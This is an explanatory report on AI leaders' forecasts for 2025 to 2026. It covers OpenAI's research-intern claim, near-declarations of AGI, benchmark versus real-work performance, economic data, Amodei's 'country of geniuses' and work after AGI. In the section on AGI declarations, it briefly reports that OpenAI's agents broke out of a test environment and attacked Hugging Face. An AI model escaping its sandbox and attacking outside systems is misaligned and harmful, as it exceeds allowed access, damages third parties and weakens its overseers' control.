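OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its research-intern goal "according to our measurements". The evidence it published is unusually detailed, but much of it concerns how heavily staff use agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown greatly.

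More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports both findings prominently alongside the company's claim of success. Real interns also need help and don't set the research agenda, so neither finding rules out calling the system an intern. But OpenAI's definition of an intern also covers tasks lasting a few days, several times longer than these, and the company reported that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

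OpenAI can fairly be said to have met the goal, because it described a modest system and published evidence that something like it exists. This is weaker evidence that it will meet its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher. Kahn describes that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas an intern needs someone to define the task. OpenAI's data show little sign of agents setting their own questions yet.

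### Did any lab declare AGI?

No lab had formally declared AGI by early December 2026, though OpenAI's leaders came close several times. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether this model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman had told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still need many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

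In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the view of Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech. The previous week, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson thought even this fell short of a singularity, because people had given the agents the task they were pursuing and OpenAI could still shut them down.

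Altman then told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. That timing is hard to reconcile with the singularity having arrived in July. OpenAI may soon announce that it has AGI, which would fulfill his forecast of AGI during Trump's term by the company's own definition. Outsiders would mostly learn from the announcement which definition OpenAI had chosen.

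### Ordinary work and the wider economy

AI looks more capable on benchmarks than in ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar environments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models ordinary tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand.

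None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from one organisation with demanding standards, so the study doesn't measure how often AI would be good enough elsewhere. But it shows that companies can't rely on a model's benchmark rank to judge how well it will do their work.

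National statistics show heavy spending on AI more clearly than they show gains from using it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributed an upward revision partly to investment in the AI build-out. But output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Buying chips adds to investment at once, but workers become more productive only after they find good uses for them, so weak productivity growth in 2026 doesn't rule out large gains later. It is still evidence against any claim that AI had already transformed the output of companies in general.

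Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs runs to May 2030, and the labour data so far can't settle it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). But high profits could lower that share without anyone losing a job. By June 2026 Amodei was writing of a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and said he warned about it so that policymakers and companies could prepare.

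### How the dates moved

Amodei's date has slipped a little. Early in 2025 he named 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI. By January 2026 he spoke of a few more years, and in February Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* summarised his view as "just a few years away". In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, still well inside his outer limit of 2030. But Anthropic's published expectation in March 2025 of powerful AI by early 2027 now looks too early by its chief executive's reckoning.

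Hassabis, by contrast, shortened his forecast. In the spring of 2025 he usually spoke of five to ten years, and during 2026 he came to see a very good chance of AGI within five. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about the figures Hassabis gave earlier in 2026, so it is clear that his timeline shortened but not by how much at each step.

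The midpoints of the two men's ranges were nearly six years apart in early 2025 and about sixteen months apart by late 2026, mostly because Hassabis revised his. He had been the most cautious of the three and had named specific abilities he thought were missing, so his revision is better evidence of progress than another early date from Amodei would have been. But the narrower gap doesn't prove the forecasts are right, because all three men watch the same benchmarks and one another's products and could all be wrong for the same reason.

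### How far to trust an interested forecaster

The charge of self-interest goes back to the first forecasts of 2025. Futurism observed that Altman's confidence about building AGI fitted perfectly with OpenAI's business proposition that it could succeed if it got ever more money and computing power. After Astra's launch, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Early dates can serve political aims too. Anthropic gave the White House its date in the same document in which it asked for 50 gigawatts of new power, and a government that expects powerful AI within two years has more reason to agree. Amodei has acknowledged that the company's advocacy for regulation gets it accused of hype and "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to suit itself.

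The leaders' commercial interests don't prove their forecasts wrong, nor do they explain everything the leaders said. Altman told excited fans in January 2025 to cut their expectations a hundredfold, and in 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, which could reduce Anthropic's sales. If warnings about a product's power also advertise it, as a cynic might argue, then self-interest explains boasts and warnings equally well, which makes the theory very hard to test.

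It is more informative to compare the leaders' forecasts with those of people who had no AI models to sell. Todd (2025), in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Hassabis's 50% chance by 2030 was close to their forecast, although the Metaculus question also required robotic skill, which his definition did not stress. Amodei was much more confident about 2027 than the Metaculus users were. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) were far more cautious. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

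Some outsiders gave dates nearly as early as Amodei's. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and had been prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. So someone could forecast such dates without a financial motive, although Kokotajlo and Amodei shared much of their background and many of their assumptions about scaling.

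Among the sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had the most useful theory of why the leaders might be wrong about pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separated progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how people work. They compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argued that exams measure the parts of a job that are easy to test, so passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

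Their theory fits the record well, because the leaders were most accurate about what models could do and least accurate about how soon companies would change. Epoch's comparison of benchmarks with real tasks supports the point about exams, and the productivity figures resemble those from the early years of electricity. Decades may still be too long an estimate for work that people already do entirely on computers, given that OpenAI's researchers went from modest to constant use of agents in about eight months. But adoption is easiest for them, since they build the agents themselves and no regulator has to approve each change.

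Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed their disagreement with Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the two groups wrote together, they agreed that models would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that a system with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed, mainly about whether such a system was close.

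The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made predictions that are easier to score. On 1 January 2025 he forecast that AGI would not arrive that year and that companies would hype agents endlessly while the agents remained far from reliable. He was right on both counts, and more accurate about agents in 2025 than Altman was. His larger argument has held up less well. Marcus held that scaling alone would not fix language models' unreliable reasoning, and that they would need help from symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In July 2025 he took models' growing use of programming tools as vindication. The proofs of 2026 partly support him, because Lean, a rule-following program, can check them line by line. But Lean can't come up with a proof, so the ideas in them are evidence for the models he doubted.

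The leaders' defenders can fairly reply that several forecasts that sounded extravagant in 2025 have come true. But good coding assistants, the research intern and the mathematical proofs all followed from one trend, the rapid improvement of models at tasks that a computer can check, so they are closer to one successful prediction than three. That prediction deserves considerable trust when a leader extends it to the next year of coding or mathematics. It is much weaker support for forecasts about jobs or company output, which depend on millions of employers whom the labs don't control or know especially well.

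## What is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"?

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of powerful AI working at once on one company's computers. He introduced it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to sum up a six-part definition of powerful AI. He then estimated how much such a country would speed up science, and his hopes for medicine and economic growth depend on that estimate. He has since used the phrase in arguments about diplomacy, jobs and war.

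### The six properties

Powerful AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei says this would allow it, for example, to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. By December 2026, AI had clearly done the first of these. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

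It must also have every tool a remote employee works with: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It could use these to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable human. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei described a country of "genius remote workers" and said the physical world would limit what they could do. He was 70% to 80% confident that AI would reach this level, and expected it to do so in two to four years.

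Powerful AI can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. In January 2026 Amodei cited a METR assessment that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours, with 50% reliability. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about twelve hours at the same reliability. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, nearly seven times as long as those twelve-hour tasks.

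It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design new ones. Amodei added in 2026 that it could also pay people to act for it.

The computers that train the model can then run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of copies on the size of computing clusters he expected by about 2027, and the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Larger models run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and he noted that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

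Finally, the copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as colleagues do, perhaps with extra training for particular jobs. Human colleagues often catch one another's mistakes because they have learned different things, but copies of one model all have the same training. On a problem where they share a blind spot, a million copies may be less useful than a million scientists. Amodei raises a similar worry about safety, writing that training techniques used across the industry may fail everywhere at once.

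When Anthropic defined powerful AI for the White House in March 2025, it kept the phrase "country of geniuses" but left out the copies and their speed, so the definition described only one genius.

### How large is the country?

One million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed could in principle do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

| Copies | At human speed | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
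|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 workers | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |

If either the number of copies or their speed falls tenfold, so does the total. But two countries with the same total may not be equally useful. Suppose a problem takes a person ten years of thinking, and each step depends on the one before. A million copies at human speed would still need ten years, because the extra copies can't start on later steps. One copy at 100 times human speed would finish in about five weeks.

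The table also assumes that copies work the same hours as human employees. A copy that never stops would work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which would make every total about four times larger. Errors, duplicated work and waiting for slow software would make the totals smaller. Amodei doesn't estimate any of these effects.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of "say, 50 million people", each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. That is within the range for one million copies, since it equals a million copies working at 50 times human speed. But he added that the country could take ten actions for every human one. If the 50 million are copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, they do the work of 500 million people. If the 50 million already accounts for speed, he has counted speed twice. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,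 Amodei wrote of 100 million geniuses and gave no speed.

The changing figures do little harm if readers take them as illustrations. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, presented the January essay's thought experiment as a forecast, with a headline claim that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

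Amodei argued in 2024 that a country of tens of millions of geniuses would not solve everything within days, remarking that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in December 2026 as a reminder of physical bottlenecks. Amodei also rejected the opposite view, that a lack of data and the slowness of society limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He said the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias had raised this as a serious concern, though he didn't think either fully believed it.

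Amodei's own view borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. This return can be close to zero, as when an air force that has run out of planes hires another pilot. He proposes asking how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and what would run short once intelligence was plentiful.

He names five such limits. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time however clever the researchers are. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

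Some systems are also too complex to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, a measurement a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only three weeks. Laws, habits and governments are a further limit because they change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. The last limit is physical law, which fixes the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

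Physical law is the only absolute limit on how much AI can speed up science. Given time, AI might replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve how doctors run clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to hold science back most at the start and to loosen later.

Waiting limits how much AI can speed up science, just as it does in AI research, and a simple formula that Amodei does not use gives the limit. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for the physical world, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. If waiting takes a tenth of the time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project goes about nine times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. Animal experiments can take months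 and human ones years, so many medical projects probably spend well over a tenth of their time waiting. Much of Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore has to come from running more projects at once, not just from making each one faster.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. If AI raised the rate to ten a year, five to ten years would bring as many major discoveries as 50 to 100 years do now. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

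Amodei's argument requires that biology is short of talent more than of anything else, and he gives several reasons to think so. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which points to skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small and looked unpromising at first, so money was not the main constraint. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. For example, he says biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

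The CRISPR example is less clear than he makes it sound. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but experiments did not show that bacteria use them as an immune system until 2007. Part of the delay was therefore spent finding out what the sequences did, not just waiting for someone clever enough to use them. Hindsight also makes successful ideas look obvious, so any fair test of how much talent matters would have to count the ideas that looked equally good and failed.

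Amodei stops at a tenfold speed-up because a hundredfold one would mean 100 years of progress in a single year, which would require too many experiments to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is also at least a hundredfold speed-up, because his main worry is calendar time. If one round of experiments takes a year, a decade has room for only ten rounds, whoever designs them. Thousands of teams working in parallel could each produce a cure that needs three rounds, but none could produce one that needs thirty. The compressed century is therefore plausible only if most of the progress ahead consists of many short chains of discovery. Amodei thinks many, and perhaps most, major discoveries are independent of one another, but he offers little evidence beyond his own experience as a biologist.

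### What he expects from it

The table lists the main gains that Amodei thought possible within five to ten years of powerful AI. He warned that the details would almost certainly prove wrong.

| Area | Possible gain | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare cancers may remain |
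| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing cases | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 | Nobody could confirm this within the period |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
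| Control of the body | People choose their weight, appearance and when to reproduce | Access may be unequal |
| Health in poor countries | About half of the benefits reach even the poorest countries | It needs a huge effort by governments and charities |
| Growth in poor countries | 20% a year | This is a "dream scenario" |

He adds a reason that applies only to the brain, which is that researchers can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on animals. He reports that neuroscientists found a mechanism in mice that AI researchers had already discovered in their models.

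Arena Magazine called the essay one of the most sophisticated and concrete treatments of AI's possible benefits. Some of its figures are concrete enough for readers to check. Amodei supports his forecast of a 95% fall in both cancer deaths and new cases by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, which fits his claim that science is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the existing trend. The trend also covers only deaths, not new cases.

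Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, and Amodei says that 20% annual growth would bring it to China's present level in five to ten years. Ten years would be about right, giving about $12,400 against China's roughly $13,000, but five years would give only about $5,000. Population growth of about 2.5% a year would reduce the ten-year figure to just under $10,000. In January 2026, Amodei recalled suggesting that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible, but did not mention that the 20% had been a dream scenario for the developing world.

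Amodei's forecast that lifespan could double has the weakest support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died. Saving a child can add 70 years to one life without extending the maximum human lifespan. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem but says he is relying on the broad trend anyway. He also points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, which is better evidence but still far from showing that human lifespan could double.

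### Bottlenecks in biology and medicine

Amodei describes a standard doubt among biologists, that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it or make it more reliable ("Garbage in, garbage out"). He replies that they are imagining a tool for analysing data, whereas powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job. It would invent methods of measurement and run experiments, through robots or by instructing people, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students.

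This answer is good on the quality of data but less convincing on the quantity, because the geniuses can't do physical lab work themselves. Ten times as many research projects would need many more benches, animals and technicians. In Amodei's terms, the country would have pilots but not enough planes. Choosing experiments better would help, as he suggests, and so would robots, but someone has to build them. If the speed-up grew steadily from nothing to tenfold over the first five years and then stayed there, biology would make about 28 years of progress in five years and 78 in ten. With that slow start, his forecast could still hold over ten years but not over five.

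Clinical trials are another bottleneck. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect a benefit. He is right about the statistics, since the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size. A drug that works four times as well needs only about a sixteenth as many patients. COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well.

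Proving that a drug is safe doesn't become easier in the same way. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait five years. Amodei hopes that simulations will eventually predict such harms, but regulators would first need evidence that the simulations are accurate.

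In June 2026 Amodei gave this bottleneck more weight, writing that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system and that without reform AI would "jam or overload" it. On that timetable, a drug that AI designed three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year ten or eleven, too late for the compressed century. He asked regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, better-chosen doses and early signs that a treatment is working.

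Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that medicine had so far solved the simple diseases. Viruses and bacteria are foreign invaders that the body has to repel, whereas cancer, Alzheimer's and schizophrenia are failures of whole systems. If so, medicine's successes in the last century are a poor guide to the next. A compressed century also brings only what scientists would otherwise have achieved by about 2100. If they would not have learned to prevent Alzheimer's by then, a tenfold speed-up won't get them there in a decade.

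The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't test the tenfold figure, because a mathematician never has to wait for a mouse to grow old.

### From cures to national security

In his 2024 essay, Amodei described the country of geniuses mainly as a research workforce. He also discussed war and dictatorship, and proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI, but most of the essay was about what the geniuses could cure or build.

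Four months later, in its statement after the Paris summit, Anthropic compared future AI to "an entirely new state" arriving on the global stage. It argued that democracies had to stay ahead, that governments should measure the security risks, and that such AI could bring the largest change to the global labour market in history. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset".

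In a January 2026 essay, Amodei treated the "country of geniuses" as a possible enemy. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million geniuses have appeared somewhere in the world. He thought a competent official would call this perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century. Quartz counted the phrase twelve times in the essay, which it read as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement" by the head of a frontier lab. In June, Amodei assigned ten million geniuses each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, intelligence and general science.

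By June 2026 the phrase had become much more political, and a new reader would have associated it with armies rather than the laboratories it suggested in 2024. This doesn't prove that he had become more pessimistic about AI. He wrote the 2024 essay about benefits and the January 2026 essay about risks, and said in each that he believed in the other side too.

### A country with an owner

The comparison with a country helps readers see why millions of copies could do things that one brilliant chatbot could not, such as run a thousand research programmes at once. It is much less useful for working out who is responsible for what the copies do.

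A country's citizens have their own interests and can disagree with one another, whereas copies of a single model all get their dispositions from one company's training. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect here, because the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. The nearest equivalent to a government in the data centre is the management of the company that owns the model. The geniuses also have no territory of their own. Their computers rely on another country's land and power grid, so the host government could regulate them, seize them or switch them off.

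The company that owns the datacenter can even increase the country's population by buying more chips. It would normally rent most of the copies to customers, some to write software and others to answer complaints. The number of geniuses working on cancer would depend on who was willing to pay for them.

Amodei's January 2026 essay describes the country in several incompatible ways. It is a possibly hostile nation in one passage and a country of mercenaries in another. Elsewhere people rent its geniuses, or a single country's military owns all of them. These descriptions suggest different responses. A government would negotiate with a foreign nation, but it would license, tax or sue a company that rents out workers. A reader who thinks only of a foreign nation may forget that a company decided to build the AI and can be held to account.

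In June 2026 Amodei warned that companies can take on some of the qualities of a state, and gave the East India Company as an example. This comparison fits the datacenter's ownership better, because the East India Company was a private business with shareholders. It also had an army. It won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757 and ruled in India until the British government took over in 1858.

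## What do the leaders say people will do after AGI?

All three leaders expect people to keep busy after AGI, but they disagree about whether anyone will pay them for it. Altman and Hassabis expect new kinds of work to replace the old. Amodei thinks paid work will last for a while and then probably run out for most people, so society will need another way to distribute income.

In October 2024, Mowshowitz's *AI #86* replied to Amodei's first essay and listed three ways to get by economically in a world with powerful AI: owning resources, selling services that people specifically want from a human, or receiving resources through some collective arrangement. Most people own little, so the leaders' pictures of ordinary life depend mainly on the other two.

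### New wants and "fake jobs"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected the most important parts of life in the 2030s to stay much as they are. People would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. But intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". Once machines build the data centres, he reasoned, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. With abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

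Altman accepted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but he expected the world to get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies that had never been realistic before. He did not say what the policies might be. He thought that many gradual changes would add up to a new social contract over a few decades. He also expected people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He said a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's workers have "fake jobs", and he hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look very fake to us and feel important to the people doing them.

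The farmer example shows that people can't easily guess what work later generations will value. But customers pay for the jobs that would baffle him, such as tax adviser and wedding photographer, because no machine has been able to do the whole job. A machine that matches people at nearly everything could do the new jobs too. Amodei made this argument in January 2026. Some 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and their descendants could move into factories because farm machinery could do only farm work. He called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". He also expected AI companies to find and fix their models' weaknesses within months, which would leave workers little time to move into work the models still did badly.

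James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter *Faster, Please!* argues for faster economic growth, read Altman more sympathetically. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he leaned towards the "gentle" view because important technologies have usually taken a while to get from the laboratory to the market. He also read the essay as persuasion, meant to counter Amodei's warnings about jobs and calm the public, only 17% of whom viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. He doubted Altman's dates because he saw no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. His argument gives Altman limited support, because it relies on change being slow, and Altman expects the transition to be gentle even though change will be fast.

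### Work that people want from people

Altman's best answer is that customers may care who does the work. He wrote that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Burleigh reported that Hassabis made a similar argument to WIRED, saying that nursing involves human empathy, so nobody would want a robot nurse. Hassabis also expected new tools to create better jobs and make workers "a little bit superhuman".

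Amodei is less sure that a human touch will protect many jobs. He wrote that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found Claude had a better bedside manner than the people caring for her and was better at the diagnosis. One family's experience with Anthropic's own product is thin evidence, but it shows a weakness in the nursing example. Patients want patience and attention, and some will accept both from a machine. Nurses still have some protection for now because Claude can't do physical tasks such as changing a dressing.

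In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes two reasons for wanting a person to do a task. For some tasks people simply prefer a human, and for others, perhaps including criminal sentencing, they believe a human ought to exercise moral judgement. Moral objections should last longer than preferences because making machines more skilful doesn't address them, but a country needs only a limited number of judges.

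Services performed by people could employ most workers only if customers spent enough on them. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed this with Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast in June 2026. The optimistic argument was that people remain scarce when automation makes other things plentiful, so anything that involves people keeps its value. Patel wondered whether such services could ever be a big part of the economy. He said audiences want a human ballerina, but nobody would have a reason to want humans in the factories and research laboratories of a fully automated economy.

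The customers also need money. Dancers and hairdressers can pay one another for performances and haircuts, but they still have to buy food, energy and computing power from the automated part of the economy. They can do that only if the owners of the machines hire them or the government gives them money from taxing the machines.

### Willpower and the compute budget

Altman gave his most hopeful account of personal agency in *Three Observations* in February 2025, writing that within a decade, perhaps everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing more than the most influential person can today. He expected agency, willfulness and determination to become extremely valuable. If AI supplies the skill, people who decide what to do and keep at it are the scarce resource. That June he added that "the idea guys", people with ideas for companies but nobody to build them, were about to have "their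 day in the sun".

This account fits the agents Altman described in February, which would be like junior colleagues who need a lot of supervision and have no big ideas of their own. With a thousand of them, a determined person could do far more. But he also forecast systems with novel insights. A system that had good ideas and never tired could supply both the ideas and the persistence. The user would still decide what they wanted, which matters a great deal in their own life, but other people would have little reason to pay them for it.

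Wealth might also matter more after AGI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people will find it harder to rise far above the resources they start with, even if a basic income keeps everyone comfortable. Today, a talented founder with no savings can win over investors because investors need talent. If they can rent that talent from a data centre, the founder has much less to offer. Someone with 1,000 AI agents would also be competing with people who could afford a million.

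Altman floated the idea of giving everyone on earth a "compute budget" that would let them use a lot of AI, although he thought driving down the price of intelligence might work as well. He only called the budget a strange-sounding idea that OpenAI was open to, though Tech Edition's *OpenAI CEO proposes 'compute budget' to widen AI access* presented it as a proposal. In September 2025 he suggested that people might eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right.

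Altman has not said how large the budget would be. Ten gigawatts of computing, which he discussed that September, would give each of eight billion people 1.25 watts, or 30 watt-hours a day. He puts an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, so everyone could ask about 88 questions a day. That would be generous for a student but far too little to run a business. OpenAI's median researcher uses just over $600 of agent time a day. Giving everyone on earth the same amount would cost nearly $5 trillion a day, around fifteen times world output. If prices fell tenfold every year, as Altman says they do, the cost would drop to 1% of world output in a little over three years. That makes the idea less absurd than it first looks, though by then the heaviest users would probably have moved on to better models and many more agents.

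A compute budget would help people more as consumers than as earners. Anyone could use it to get medical advice, tuition or help with a legal dispute. But it would be hard to earn a living with it, because billions of others with the same budget could make whatever a person was selling.

### Radical abundance

Hassabis calls the good outcome "radical abundance". He expects AGI to solve "root-node problems", such as finding new sources of energy and curing terrible diseases. In his WIRED interview, he used water as an example. Desalination already works, but it takes a lot of energy. If AI helped to make fusion power cheap and plentiful, people would have much less reason to compete for fresh water. He hoped such abundance would make life less of a zero-sum game, provided that people shared the gains.

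This is plausible for water, since people mostly want enough of it, but much less plausible for things in fixed supply. Altman conceded in *Three Observations* that luxury goods and limited resources might become more expensive even as many other goods became dramatically cheaper. Two families can't both own the house with the best view, however cheap energy is. Richer people may even compete harder for such houses, because they have more money left to bid with.

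Hassabis has acknowledged gaps in his picture. He told WIRED that the economy after AGI would need new theories, and wondered why economists were not working harder on them. He also wanted philosophers and social scientists to help society change its outlook. At Davos in January 2026, he said replacing the meaning people get from their jobs might be harder than solving the economic problem. But he has said very little about what people would live on if the better jobs he expects did not appear.

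### Comparative advantage, and where it stops working

In 2024, Amodei agreed with economists who argued that people would keep their jobs at first. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the remaining 10% and finish ten times as much. Even if AI became better than people at everything, he wrote, comparative advantage could keep them employed for a time. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at every task, as long as each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least.

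Suppose an AI system with a robot body and a person can each review contracts or cook meals.

| Worker | Contracts per hour | Meals per hour | Contracts given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten contract reviews for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only one. If ten people each cook for an hour, the AI system can skip an hour of cooking and review 100 contracts instead. The people review ten fewer contracts in total, so together they and the AI system have the same ten meals as before and 90 more contract reviews. Both sides gain if they trade each meal for more than one but fewer than ten contract reviews.

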